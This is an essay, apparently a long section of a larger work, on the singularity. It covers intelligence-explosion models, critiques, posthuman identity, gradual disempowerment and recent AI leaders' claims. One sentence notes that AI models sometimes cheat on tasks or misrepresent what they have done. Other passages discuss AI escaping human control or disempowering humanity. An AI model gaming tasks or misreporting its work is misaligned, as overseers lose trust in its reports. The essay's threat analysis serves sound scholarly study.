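Better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, but this doesn't remove the compute bottleneck if a useful experiment must be a fixed fraction of the size of the largest training run. Developers then use the same improvements to make that run more ambitious, and the experiments have to grow with it. In the main analysis of *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) found that researchers' thinking could readily replace computing power. But according to Chan and colleagues, the paper's data suggest that software alone could not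 produce an explosion if experiments must keep pace with the largest runs. This pessimistic assumption may be wrong, because researchers can already predict some results from very small experiments.

Some steps also take time regardless of how good the researchers are. A big training run can last three months or more. If every improvement had to wait for one, laboratories could complete at most four rounds of improvement a year. They can partly avoid this limit by improving a model after its initial training.

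A shortage of chips would not rule out every kind of explosion, because AI can help design and manufacture chips too. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes one driven by software alone, one that also needs better chip designs, and one that needs AI to speed up chip production as well. Production has the longest delays because it requires building factories, so an explosion that depended on it would give people more warning.

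### AI research by machines

These estimates matter only if AI can do AI research, and the evidence on that has changed quickly. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's approved code written by AI rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to more than 80 per cent in May 2026. Between March and August 2026, the share of the company's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent to 26 per cent. An automated system has also come up with research ideas, run the experiments and written a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference, though workshops can be less strict than the conferences.

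In 2023, the best AI systems could do research tasks that took human experts seconds. They can now do some that take hours or days. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, tracks the length of the tasks that models complete half the time. Chan and colleagues calculate that this length has doubled about every three months since 2024. If this continues, by mid-2028 AI will be able to do projects that take a person several months.

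There could be millions of such researchers. OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. On one test of AI research, models used about 500,000 tokens on a task lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by a factor of ten either way. This assumes that a machine as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's models.

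AI models still have serious weaknesses. They sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent what they have done, and GPT-6 fails to solve some debugging problems that experienced OpenAI researchers can solve in hours or days.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimated how close the feedback is to sustaining itself, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score. In their model, progress would keep accelerating without more people or chips if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They put the actual gain at about 9 per cent per point since the first coding agents appeared, and think it has been rising. This is consistent with an r above 1, because r describes what would happen after machines had taken over all the research.

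Klainerman's doubts about self-improvement concern the goals AI works toward, such as writing faster code, which people still supply. He asks what goal could have led a machine from Newton's mechanics to general relativity. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that rewrites its own coding software, tests each change on programming problems that people chose (Klainerman). If he is right that new concepts will remain human work, Tadepalli's capability condition may fail, because there would be a task AI can't do. But he would also need to show that AI research depends on such concepts, since much recent progress has come from many smaller improvements to training and efficiency.

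### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) is the best-known academic case against an intelligence explosion. He argued that an explosion would require growth to keep accelerating for a long time, and that Chalmers and Bostrom had not given the strong evidence that such an extraordinary claim needs. He also gave four reasons to expect growth to slow: good ideas become harder to find, the slowest part of a process holds back the rest, physics limits how far computers can improve, and large increases in computing often produce only modest increases in what machines can do.

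The point about ideas is correct, but the equation already allows for it by letting p fall below 1. It remains uncertain whether the supply of AI researchers would grow fast enough to compensate. In most fields where economists have measured the problem, including farming and medicine, improved products such as better wheat varieties did not do research themselves.

Physical limits would end any explosion, though perhaps only after intelligence had increased greatly. Chalmers thought it would be surprising if evolution had recently brought human brains close to the highest intelligence possible.

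The last objection could be the most damaging. If a machine's contribution to research rises only with the logarithm of A, each tenfold improvement in software adds the same amount, and no value of q will produce an explosion while p is below 1. The reply is that efficiency gains increase the number of researchers as well as their intelligence, and twice as many researchers can do up to twice as much work. This answers Thorstad's objection if having more researchers can make up for a lack of talent, which Tadepalli doubts.

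Thorstad's demand for strong evidence has held up well. Later estimates give good reason to take an intelligence explosion seriously, but most of their ranges include values of r at which it would not happen.

### Where the threshold fits among the three schools

Yudkowsky associates the intelligence explosion with Good, accelerating change with Kurzweil and the event horizon with Vinge. Good's school makes the strong claim that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, a condition like r above 1. Yudkowsky compared this process to a nuclear chain reaction and expected progress to run at the speed of transistors instead of neurons.

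In the same post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he complained that many other definitions of the singularity contained no argument, because he thought a proper school needs premises and a conclusion. His example was the Extropians' moment of fastest progress, and he asked what made that moment interesting apart from its definition.

By that standard, the threshold sense is not a fourth school, because it leaves the cause open and so has a conclusion but no premises of its own. Any of the three schools might supply the premises. Accelerating change could overwhelm institutions, minds beyond our understanding could take over decisions, and an intelligence explosion could produce those minds quickly. Von Neumann's crowded planet belongs to none of the schools, but it could lead to the same outcome.

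Anyone who predicts the threshold without saying what would cause it is open to a complaint Yudkowsky made. He mocked what he called "apocalyptism", the belief that some huge unspecified thing is going to happen.

Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, found that careful accounts of the singularity share acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. The threshold sense is closest to discontinuity, which Eden illustrates with Ulam's sentence. But that sentence doesn't mention superintelligence, so Eden's own example lacks one of the features Eden says these accounts share. Eden also separates a future of superintelligent machines from one in which people enhance themselves. Good's argument mainly concerns machines and More's mainly concerns people, but either kind of future could cross the threshold.

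### One without the other

Slow enhancement could end the human condition without an intelligence explosion. If doctors gave each generation a fixed ten more years of healthy life than the one before, people would live to 180 after ten generations, or about three centuries. With similar small changes to memory, mood and reasoning, eventually nobody would live as people do now. The change would not accelerate, because no generation would improve the methods used on the next.

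Even if enhanced people improved the methods, the process might stall. Chalmers expected biological brains to run into limits of speed and design, so he thought enhancement that kept a biological core would be at most the first stage of an explosion. That first stage could still be enough to cross the threshold. Software with an r of 0.8 could also cross it if a thousandfold improvement made the software cheaper than human workers at nearly everything.

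An intelligence explosion that leaves most human life unchanged is harder to imagine but still possible. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" abilities, which help AI improve its own algorithms, from "broad" abilities, which matter to the rest of the economy. An explosion requires only the narrow abilities to feed back into AI development. AI could become extremely good at making its successors cheaper to train while learning little about nursing, building houses or running a government, perhaps because it lacked data on them. Cunningham and colleagues expect that such an explosion would probably also reach mathematics and much of programming, where answers are easy to check. Mathematicians and programmers would be affected, but most people might go on working, ageing and voting much as before.

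An explosion in broad abilities might also change daily life less than expected. Chan and colleagues accept that constraints like those More describes could slow even generally superhuman machines. The machines might also leave people alone, as in Vinge's scenario where they live on a neutron star.

Such a quiet outcome might not last. Chalmers noted that a machine that is good at designing machines may be able to design another that has the abilities it lacks. An explosion would therefore make the threshold considerably more likely, though neither implies the other.

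The table compares the main versions of the idea. The entries for von Neumann and Ulam draw on von Neumann's 1955 essay and Ulam's single sentence.

| | What grows | Cause of the change | How suddenly | Can people foresee what follows? | What ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Ulam | Technology and the area it affects | Probably a lack of room on Earth | A crisis over several decades | No, "nobody can say" | Human affairs "as we know them" |
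| Vinge | Intelligence, through computers or biology | Minds greater than human | Anything from hours to more than a century | Very little | The human era, in which people decide what happens |
| More | People's power over their own bodies and minds | Many technologies, mostly used by choice | Fast by historical standards, but continuous | Partly, and the horizon moves | Ageing, inevitable death and present mental limits |
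| Kurzweil | Computing power and technology in general | Accelerating returns, then a merger with AI | A smooth curve that becomes very steep by about 2045 | Yes, well enough to give dates | Intelligence confined to biological brains |
| Good | The intelligence of machines | Machines that design better machines | An explosion after the first ultraintelligent machine | No, the change is "unimaginable" | The need for human inventors, and possibly humanity |

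## Would crossing the threshold end humanity or change its form?

Extinction is only one way human life might fail to continue in its present form. People might survive, even in comfort, but lose control over what happens in the world. They might survive with bodies and minds so altered that "human" no longer describes them. Or some people might stay as they are and live beside posthumans.

People could coexist with their superhuman successors and still lose control to them. This happens in the best future Vinge could imagine, where the superhuman minds treat unaltered people kindly. Losing control could also lead to extinction, since people who control nothing may be unable to prevent it.

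Coexistence fits the threshold sense least easily because some people still live ordinary human lives, as in More's surge. It counts as crossing the threshold only if posthumans change those lives too, for instance if nobody needs unaltered people's work any more and laws mostly concern posthuman problems.

### What farming and industry left alone

The phrase "in its present form" is too broad if it covers any great change in daily life, because the rise of farming and the rise of industry would then count as thresholds too. Humans hunted and gathered for nearly all of their roughly 300,000 years, until farming brought villages, states and inherited land. Around 1800 most people still farmed, and about two in five children died before age five. Industry has since moved most workers off the land, and fewer than one child in twenty now dies that young.

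If the threshold is any change that ends human life in its present form, humanity has crossed it at least twice, with farming and with industry. Von Neumann's crisis looks like another such crossing if it was about running out of room, since people in a world without space for separate states would still be mortal and govern one another. Anyone who expects something unprecedented has to name a feature of human life that survived both earlier changes but would not survive this one.

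The "present form" of human life could plausibly refer to mortality, which is central for More; biology, which matters most to Kurzweil; humans' status as the most capable minds on the planet, which Good and Vinge both expected to change; or human control over what happens, which Vinge's phrase "human era" implies.

None of these is as clear as it looks. Ending ageing would not end death. If people stayed as healthy as they were in youth but one in a thousand still died each year from accidents and violence, half would die within about 700 years. Biology alone is a poor dividing line, because an uploaded person might live much as before, while a biological person who never aged would not. And humans might never notice that they were no longer the most capable minds if the more capable ones stayed on Vinge's neutron star.

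Control is the hardest to define. Nobody has ever controlled history as a whole, and foragers never collectively decided to take up farming. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats human influence as a quantity between 0 and 1, but acknowledges that measuring it requires judging which forms of influence matter and whose interests count. A medieval peasant had almost no say in how the king ruled, but the king needed the peasant's grain, which gave him some reason to keep peasants alive.

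Farming also gives some idea of what coexistence might be like. Some of the Hadza people of Tanzania still live largely by hunting and gathering. But farmers took most of the good land, and foragers held on mainly where farming was difficult. Farmers could do this without bearing foragers any ill will.

### Can a person survive becoming posthuman?

It is unclear whether people who became posthuman would survive the change or be replaced by someone else. Max More worked on this question in his 1995 doctoral dissertation, *The Diachronic Self*. In *Abstract*, More (2014) describes the dissertation as filling out the theory of personal identity that the British philosopher Derek Parfit presented in *Reasons and Persons*.

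According to Parfit, no soul or other inner essence makes someone the same person from one year to the next; there are only psychological links. Some are direct, such as remembering last week's dinner or carrying out a plan made in the spring. Parfit calls the degree of direct linkage connectedness. Continuity is a chain of overlapping links. A man of eighty may have almost nothing in common with the boy he was at four but still be continuous with him, because each year of his life connects strongly to the next.

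In *The Diachronic Self, chapter 3* (2014), More argued that continuity is enough for survival, even if connectedness eventually falls to zero. Suppose a woman loses 1 per cent of her remaining original characteristics every month and gains new ones. After ten years she has about 30 per cent of them left, and after fifty years less than a quarter of 1 per cent. On this view, if the changes came gradually enough, she is still alive, though extremely different.

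More did not want to lose himself so completely. He hoped to keep most of his characteristics while they became a small part of someone "magnificently grander". This is possible because connectedness measures how much of the earlier person remains, not how much of the later person is new, so someone who learns ten languages loses nothing by it. More also thought some links mattered far more than others, with values and long-term projects near the top and memories near the bottom. If he woke up with Winston Churchill's memories but stayed timid and uninterested in politics, he would not be Churchill.

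The speed of change also matters. *The Diachronic Self, chapter 4* (2014) claims that a sudden, drastic improvement can end a person just as a massive stroke can. Parfit had suggested that a person survives from one day to the next if at least half of the usual links remain. But More pointed out that someone who lost 40 per cent of their characteristics every day would have only about an eighth left after four days, and he doubted that anyone could come through this intact. He proposed instead that people survive as long as they can assimilate the changes, which means making each new belief, desire or ability work with the rest. He declined to set a numerical limit.

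If More is right, a person who became posthuman over thirty years could survive the change, while someone who acquired an identical mind in an afternoon would not. A surge would then be much safer for the people going through it than Vinge's hard takeoff, even if both had the same end result.

Humanity could also end without anybody dying, if everyone gradually became posthuman and no new humans were born. In the same way, a town could end up with no children without any child dying, if they all grew up and no more were born.

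### A dilemma about wanting to survive

Weir (2024), in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, argues that many transhumanists need two incompatible views of the self. They think people can survive uploading because a person is a pattern, which a computer could carry as well as a brain could. But they want to be uploaded because they care intensely about their own survival. Weir follows Parfit in thinking that such concern makes sense only if identity is something deeper than a pattern.

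If a woman's mind were uploaded to a computer, then on Parfit's view the upload would be her, so she would have survived. If her mind were uploaded to two computers at once, the uploads would be two different people. They couldn't both be her, and neither would have a better claim than the other, so it seems that she would not have survived. Yet the second upload couldn't have made the first one any worse. Parfit concluded that she should care about whether her memories and plans continue, not about whether the person on the computer is really her. If he is right, the usual reason for wanting to become posthuman is much weaker than it seemed.

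More had answered Parfit on this point almost thirty years earlier. People used to believe that living things contained a vital force. When biologists found that there was no such force, nobody concluded that living things were not really alive or that life mattered less. More wrote that someone who stops believing in an unchanging inner self has likewise only corrected a mistake about what survival consists of, and still has the particular interests, values and goals that they cared about having all along.

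This seems right about ordinary life, where people still fear death whatever they think about souls. It deals less well with the two uploads. More could say that he wants his values and projects to continue, on however many computers. But somebody else who shared his values could then carry them on nearly as well. He partly accepted this when discussing the philosopher Raymond Martin's imagined operation, which instantly turns patients into the people they most want to be but erases their memories. In More's view, most patients would survive, because they would not choose an ideal self with different values. He conceded that some would not survive, and that they might choose the operation anyway.

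That concession makes it harder to distinguish transformation from extinction. According to an article in Nautilus, people who do not believe in selves might still want a superintelligent "successor". They might consider a world where humans had died out and left worthy successors about as good as one where humans had become those successors, though most people would see an enormous difference. The sociologist James Hughes, himself a transhumanist, complained in *Transhumanism and Personal Identity* (2013) that transhumanists had yet to grapple with doubts about a lasting self. This is a little unfair to More, who had written a dissertation on those doubts.

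Weir's objection is aimed at people who want to replace their whole nervous system. It is much weaker against someone who wants to stop ageing and otherwise stay the same, so a surge driven by medicine could avoid most of it.

### Posthuman or postbiological?

In the 2002 exchange between More and Kurzweil, More mentioned "the remaining human future", which he thought might last 25 years, 50 years or more. He argued that the longer someone expected it to last, the more reason they had to save heavily rather than spend almost everything.

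Kurzweil preferred to call the later period "post biological" rather than "post human", because he thought its inhabitants could properly be considered human and would still hold our better values. He thought "nothing of true value needs to be lost", and worried that talk of a remaining human future would make people think they were about to lose something profound. He blamed much of the opposition to new technology on that belief.

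He had not been consistent about the word. Earlier in the same exchange, he had predicted a "posthumanist period" in which machine intelligence would vastly exceed that of unenhanced humans. More has kept to "posthuman", and wrote in his 2013 essay that people could become "something no longer accurately described as human". He contrasted his movement's view with that of the biologist Julian Huxley, who in 1957 used "transhumanism" for "man remaining man, but transcending himself". Kurzweil's position is closer to Huxley's.

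Part of this dispute is only about what "human" means. People who give up their bodies stop being human if being human requires a human body, but they may remain human if it requires human values. Kurzweil also made a factual claim that the new intelligence would be human because people would design it and base it on the brain. But human origins don't guarantee human values, just as people descend from apes but don't share most of an ape's concerns. Kurzweil seems to have known this, since he added that human values were "what we need to strive for". The word "need" matters because people might keep everything of value, but only if somebody makes sure of it.

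### Losing control without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose control of their future without a sudden event or a machine trying to seize power. Economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they can't function without people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI could do all this work better and more cheaply, much of the pressure to treat people well would disappear.

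Competition would make it hard to resist replacing people with AI. A company that, out of loyalty, kept its human managers would lose business to one that did not, and a country that insisted on human generals might fear one that had replaced them. Losses in one area would also weaken people in others. Workers who lost their jobs, for instance, would have less money to support a political party, and AI-written news and entertainment might persuade them that nothing was wrong.

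Machines also replaced workers during the industrial revolution, but they could do only some of the workers' tasks, and people moved into new jobs that machines could not do. Kulveit and colleagues think AI may differ because it could compete with people in nearly all mental work, including any new jobs.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose people start with all the income in an economy, which then grows by 20 per cent a year while their income grows by 3 per cent. After thirty years they are about 2.4 times richer, but their share of all income has fallen to about 1 per cent. This relative disempowerment might feel like a golden age. It becomes absolute if the machines' demand for land and energy raises prices faster than people's incomes grow, until people can no longer afford what they need. They think the process could end in extinction.

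The early stages may look harmless. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that people will probably compete against teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete against AI alone. An office of a hundred people might shrink to ten with AI assistants, and those ten would feel more powerful than before.

The philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three kinds of disempowerment, summarised in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026). AI systems might actively exercise power over people, undermine people's power to get what they want, or play the main part in determining humanity's future. Gradual disempowerment could bring about the third kind without anyone giving humans orders.

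One criticism of the argument comes from Jedlička (2026). In *Why do we need social singularity?*, he objects that people in such scenarios slide toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. All of the feedback makes things worse, and nobody strikes, riots, founds a party or changes the law. Jedlička expects serious conflict, which could slow AI's spread, reverse it or send different countries in different directions. He proposes the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society that people bring about because they expect advanced AI. Such a break might happen before anyone has built the AI, just as a bank can fail because its customers believe it will.

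He is surely right that people would resist. But a strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that to change. Resistance is therefore likely to work much better early on, while people are still needed. This makes Jedlička's point about expectations more important, because people who see the danger coming can act before they lose their leverage.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online commentary, questions whether handing decisions to AI would be bad, since humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and an AI that had their interests at heart might govern better. Its rough guess is that gradual disempowerment is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

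Even if AI governed well, people might still worry about whether the arrangement could be undone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the goals, the rules and who is in charge. They are permanently disempowered only if they lose both their influence and every realistic way to regain it.

### Would anything essential be lost?

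Transhumanists who welcome crossing the threshold argue that human life in its present form is bad. Bostrom, whom Weir quotes, noted that 150,000 people die every day without access to the technologies that might have made them posthuman. At that rate, a ten-year delay would mean about 550 million more deaths, if those technologies would have saved everyone. That is a powerful reason to hurry, unless hurrying makes extinction more likely, in which case far more people could die.

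Critics reply that transhumanists misunderstand what they want to improve. Corby (2024), in *An Innate Despair*, thinks their optimism hides despair about the human condition. He draws on C. S. Lewis, who warned that people with full power to remake themselves would end up treating human beings as raw material, which he called the abolition of man. Max More would reject the charge of despair, since he told Kurzweil that humans are a work in progress and that nobody should despise or pity them.

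Corby also borrows a more precise argument from the bioethicist Leon Kass. People need a standard of what is better to call a change an improvement. If human nature supplies that standard and people are free to alter human nature, they have nothing left to judge by, and "enhancement" just means change.

One answer, suggested by More's dissertation, is that people can judge each change by the values they already hold. Someone who values honesty will not choose to become a brilliant liar. But values can drift. A person might approve of a hundred small changes, judging each by the values they held at the time, and end up with values they would have hated at the start. More discussed Parfit's example of a young revolutionary who fears turning into a contented supporter of the status quo. He agreed that the young man would survive the change but what mattered to him would not. Kass's objection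 therefore has some force against a long series of enhancements, even if it fails against any single one. Education and ordinary ageing carry the same risk, though over a much shorter life.

Other critics fear a loss that would not require posthumans. In *Being Human in the Age of AI*, Poerwandari (2026) contrasts Kurzweil's work with that of the psychologist Sherry Turkle, who thinks people may come to prefer machines as companions because machines don't need looking after. Poerwandari's team has interviewed people who tell a chatbot to act as their romantic partner. If such relationships became normal, something important about human life would change even if bodies, lifespans and governments did not.

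The philosopher Rosi Braidotti does not object to posthuman change itself, but in *Posthuman Ethics for AI* (2025) she asks who will get the enhancements, for what purpose, and who will decide. She distrusts the word "we" here because societies have never treated everyone as fully human. Her concern matters most if altered and unaltered people live side by side. More imagined such a mixture resulting from people's choices, but it could just as easily result from what they could afford.

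The philosopher John Harris, also quoted by Corby, mocked defenders of human nature by comparing them to apes who tried to block evolution so that ape nature would survive. But chimpanzees, which descend from the same ancestors as we do, are now endangered, mainly because of what their more capable human relatives have done, so an ape who foresaw this might have been right to object.

### A secular apocalypse?

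Some scholars interpret the singularity as a religious idea in technical language. Robert Geraci, who studies religion and technology, made the best-known case for this in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He argued that popular writing by roboticists and futurists such as Moravec and Kurzweil follows the pattern of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. In both, believers feel out of place in a flawed world, expect a perfect one to replace it soon, and look forward to living there in purified bodies. In the modern version, the flaw is biology and the purified body is a machine or a simulation.

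The resemblance is real, and More himself had warned of people who passively await the singularity as a "Future Rapture". Few transhumanists are religious, however, and More cites a 2005 pilot study in which people with stronger religious attitudes were less likely to accept transhumanist ideas. This doesn't refute Geraci, because people can absorb a story's structure from their culture without holding the beliefs that produced it.

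But a forecast's resemblance to religious prophecy does not determine whether it is true. The American preacher William Miller and his followers expected Christ to return by October 1844, and they were wrong because their reading of the Bible was not evidence about the date. In 1945 a few physicists knew that a single bomb could destroy a city with fire from the sky, although that sounded much like the Book of Revelation.

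Geraci's comparison can explain why people might believe in the singularity whether or not it is coming. If they would be equally eager to believe in either case, their eagerness is not evidence for or against it. Someone who gave the singularity a 10 per cent chance before hearing about these believers should still give it 10 per cent afterwards, and look instead at the arguments about computers, medicine and institutions.

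The comparison also helps identify which claims to check most carefully. People might add a near date, a guaranteed happy ending or a special reward for believers to a forecast because they want these things to be true. Gradual disempowerment has none of these features, so Geraci's pattern gives little reason to suspect that wishful thinking produced it.

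## Has the threshold been reached?

Geraci's comparison is a reason to be wary of predictions that the singularity will come soon. Since 2025, several leaders of AI companies have gone further and said that it has already begun. They did not all mean the same thing, and the best known of them, Sam Altman of OpenAI, has since softened his claim.

### What the AI leaders said

In *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay posted on 10 June 2025, Altman (2025) wrote: "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He thought humanity was close to building digital superintelligence, and that so far this was "much less weird than it seems like it should be". He also wrote that "the singularity happens bit by bit", a line quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims "ChatGPT is already more powerful than any human who has ever lived"*. Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, took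 the horizon to be the point at which AI begins to improve itself.

Altman's description sounds like More's surge, and it also fits the physics, since someone crossing an event horizon need not notice it. The ordinariness of life in 2025 was therefore no evidence against his claim that we had crossed one. For the same reason, nobody could have confirmed the claim by looking around.

Klainerman notes that in February 2025 Elon Musk, then head of the AI company xAI, said humanity was "on the event horizon of the singularity". LaPresse (2026) quotes him as saying in January 2026 that "we have entered the technological singularity", which he described as a point of no return. At Davos the same month he made a testable prediction. According to The Star's *Elon Musk says ‘singularity’ is here* (2026), he thought AI might be "smarter than any human" by the end of 2026 and would be by the end of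 2027. His record with such dates is poor. Electrek (2026) reports that in 2024 he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches human ability in all areas, by 2025, and then moved the date to 2026.

Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, closed Google's developer conference on 19 May 2026 by saying "We're at the foothills of the singularity". He told Semafor that by the singularity he meant "the era that we're in". An era can begin without anyone passing a point of no return, and Hassabis still placed the decisive event in the future. Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reports that he expected AGI in about four years, or sooner. At an event described by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), he added that in ten years people would recognise this period as the foothills.

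Altman made his strongest statement in a podcast released on 25 July 2026, saying "We're now, like, in the singularity" (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, 2026). Musk repeated his own claim a few days later. But on 6 December Altman said only that the San Francisco crowd was right that "we are on the eve of the singularity" (Stanciuc, *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*, 2026).

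In eighteen months, during which AI advanced enormously, Altman went from saying we were past the horizon to saying it was the evening before. If he meant the same thing throughout, at least one of his three statements was wrong. The most charitable explanation is that he meant different things. In 2025 he seems to have had self-improvement in mind, but by December 2026 he was asking what daily life would be like once AI could make discoveries at an incredible rate.

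### Marcus's reply

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the AI companies, responded in the summer of 2026 with *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*. He complained that as far as he knew none of these speakers had defined "singularity", and that nobody except him had bothered to ask for a definition.

Musk and Hassabis did each say something about what they meant, but a point of no return and "the era that we're in" are too loose to test, and journalists have supplied their own definitions. ABC News defines the singularity as the point at which AI can improve itself. Stanciuc defines it as the point at which change outruns people's ability to follow it. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, describes AI that escapes both human control and human comprehension. Someone who read all three articles could reasonably conclude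 that they describe three different events, each of which has happened or is about to happen.

Marcus then checked the world against several definitions himself and found that it met none of them. People could still switch AI off, had not merged with machines, and could still predict the future to some extent. The age of abundance that Musk promises had not arrived, and some employers who had boasted of replacing staff with AI were quietly hiring again. To test for Good's ultraintelligent machine, Marcus used ten tasks from a bet he had made eighteen months earlier with the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage. He judged that AI could do at most two of them, and he thought superintelligence would most likely not come this decade.

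Marcus's count is out of date in mathematics. One of his ten tasks was to turn proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check, and another was to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. AI has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem and supplied a computer-checked proof. There is no Nobel Prize for mathematics, but mathematicians had ranked this problem among the seven most important in their field. AI still hasn't done other tasks on the list, such as writing a book good enough to win a Pulitzer Prize. Marcus's wider conclusion doesn't depend on the exact count, because Good's definition covers every intellectual activity, so one clear failure is enough to show that AI hasn't met it.

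### Can people still see ahead?

If the singularity is a prediction horizon, the best evidence of whether it has been reached is how well recent forecasts have done. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored eighteen months of forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, did worst along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that a forecaster would have done quite well by expecting what these leaders promised within six months to arrive in six to eighteen months.

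| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, higher than most) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes four times in five | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
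| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves a problem of Millennium Prize standard | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| Large effects on output and employment | None yet | None yet |

In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median forecast for the mathematics milestone was 2054, but it was reached in less than two years. Todd had given it a 7 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, did predict it in July 2025, and Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

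Even so, most of these errors are about dates, and nearly all are in the same direction. If the future had become unknowable, forecasters should have missed in both directions, and no correction would have helped. But Todd noticed that he was underestimating the trend, adjusted by the end of 2025, and forecast more accurately afterwards.

Detailed scenarios have partly held up too. The best known is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, which described month by month how AI might reach superintelligence. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped to write the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) that progress was running at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and later raised their estimate to 75 per cent. At that pace, something the scenario placed two years ahead would take two years and eight months. They were assessing their own forecast, but Todd also rates it among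 the most accurate, and thinks events have moved 70 to 90 per cent as fast as it described.

Altman gives a gloomier account from his own experience. In the December interview, as translated by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*山姆奥特曼最新访谈*, 2026), he says that people in 2000 could predict 2020 fairly accurately and people in 2020 could roughly see 2025, but that he has no confident picture of 2029. By these figures, foresight has shrunk from twenty years to five and then to about two. The horizon has still moved forward, from 2020 to 2025 to the end of 2028, as More expected. But if foresight keeps shrinking at its rate since 2020, about five months a year, people will reach the horizon in the early 2030s.

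That calculation rests on one man's impressions, and he remembers the future as easier to predict in 2000 than it was. Few people then foresaw what smartphones and social media would do to daily life. Altman's statement is also about AI and its effects, and many other things about 2029 are easy to predict, such as roughly how many ten-year-olds there will be.

A prediction horizon would have arrived if the best forecasters could no longer do better than someone who knows nothing, even over a short period such as a year. Suppose they give probabilities for a few hundred yes-or-no questions about elections, prices, births, wars and technology. Someone who answers 50 per cent every time has an average squared error of 0.25, whatever the outcomes. If skilled forecasters did no better than that year after year, they would have shown no ability to predict these events. Their record to December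 2026 is far better than this. They have misjudged how fast one technology would advance, but correctly judged that most of the economy would carry on much as before.

### Have machines exceeded people?

AI has reached the threshold in proving difficult theorems. The Navier–Stokes solution came in September, and on 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated manuscripts across many mathematical fields. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Mathematicians had been trying to prove this conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers since 1859.

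Klainerman replies that proving theorems is only part of mathematics. In the 1820s Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois then explained why, by connecting each equation to the symmetries of its solutions. Mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's proof, but Galois's idea transformed algebra. Klainerman thinks AI has so far produced results more like Abel's, and he criticises the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman for predicting in July that within a few years AI would also propose insightful definitions and conjectures. The distinction is a good one, but Klainerman is asking more of AI than most people would have in 2024, when few experts expected it to match Abel this soon.

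AI's success in mathematics may not carry over to other intellectual work. Klainerman observes that AI does best on clearly defined tasks in restricted fields, where human judgment directs it and it can build on verified results. A computer can check a proof line by line, so thousands of agents can try different approaches and keep the one that works. No existing program can reliably check whether a research report makes the right points, so AI may improve more slowly at such work.

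A machine would meet Good's definition if specialists in every intellectual field chose the hardest tasks they could judge, and blind judges always preferred the machine's work to the best person's. By that standard, Musk's Davos prediction has not come true with a few weeks of 2026 left, though he allowed until the end of 2027.

Vinge's version sets a different test. He expected things to change once "the creative impetus would not be from us", so the test is whether most important discoveries come from questions AI chose. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) notes that people still select the research goals and validate the results. The Navier–Stokes problem, for example, was on a list that mathematicians drew up in 2000.

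The definition ABC News and Kahn use, in which AI begins to improve itself, is the easiest to meet. AI already writes most of the code at leading laboratories, and the evidence from AI research suggests it does a growing share of the rest of the work. If any contribution by AI to better AI counts, the singularity has arrived, though with so little notice that the word seems too strong. Strong evidence of an intelligence explosion would be a laboratory where progress kept speeding up after its human researchers had stopped contributing and its supply of chips had stopped growing.

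The merger of humans with AI that Kurzweil predicts is further off. It would require many healthy people to think with the help of AI connected directly to their brains, and none do yet.

### Could people still stop it?

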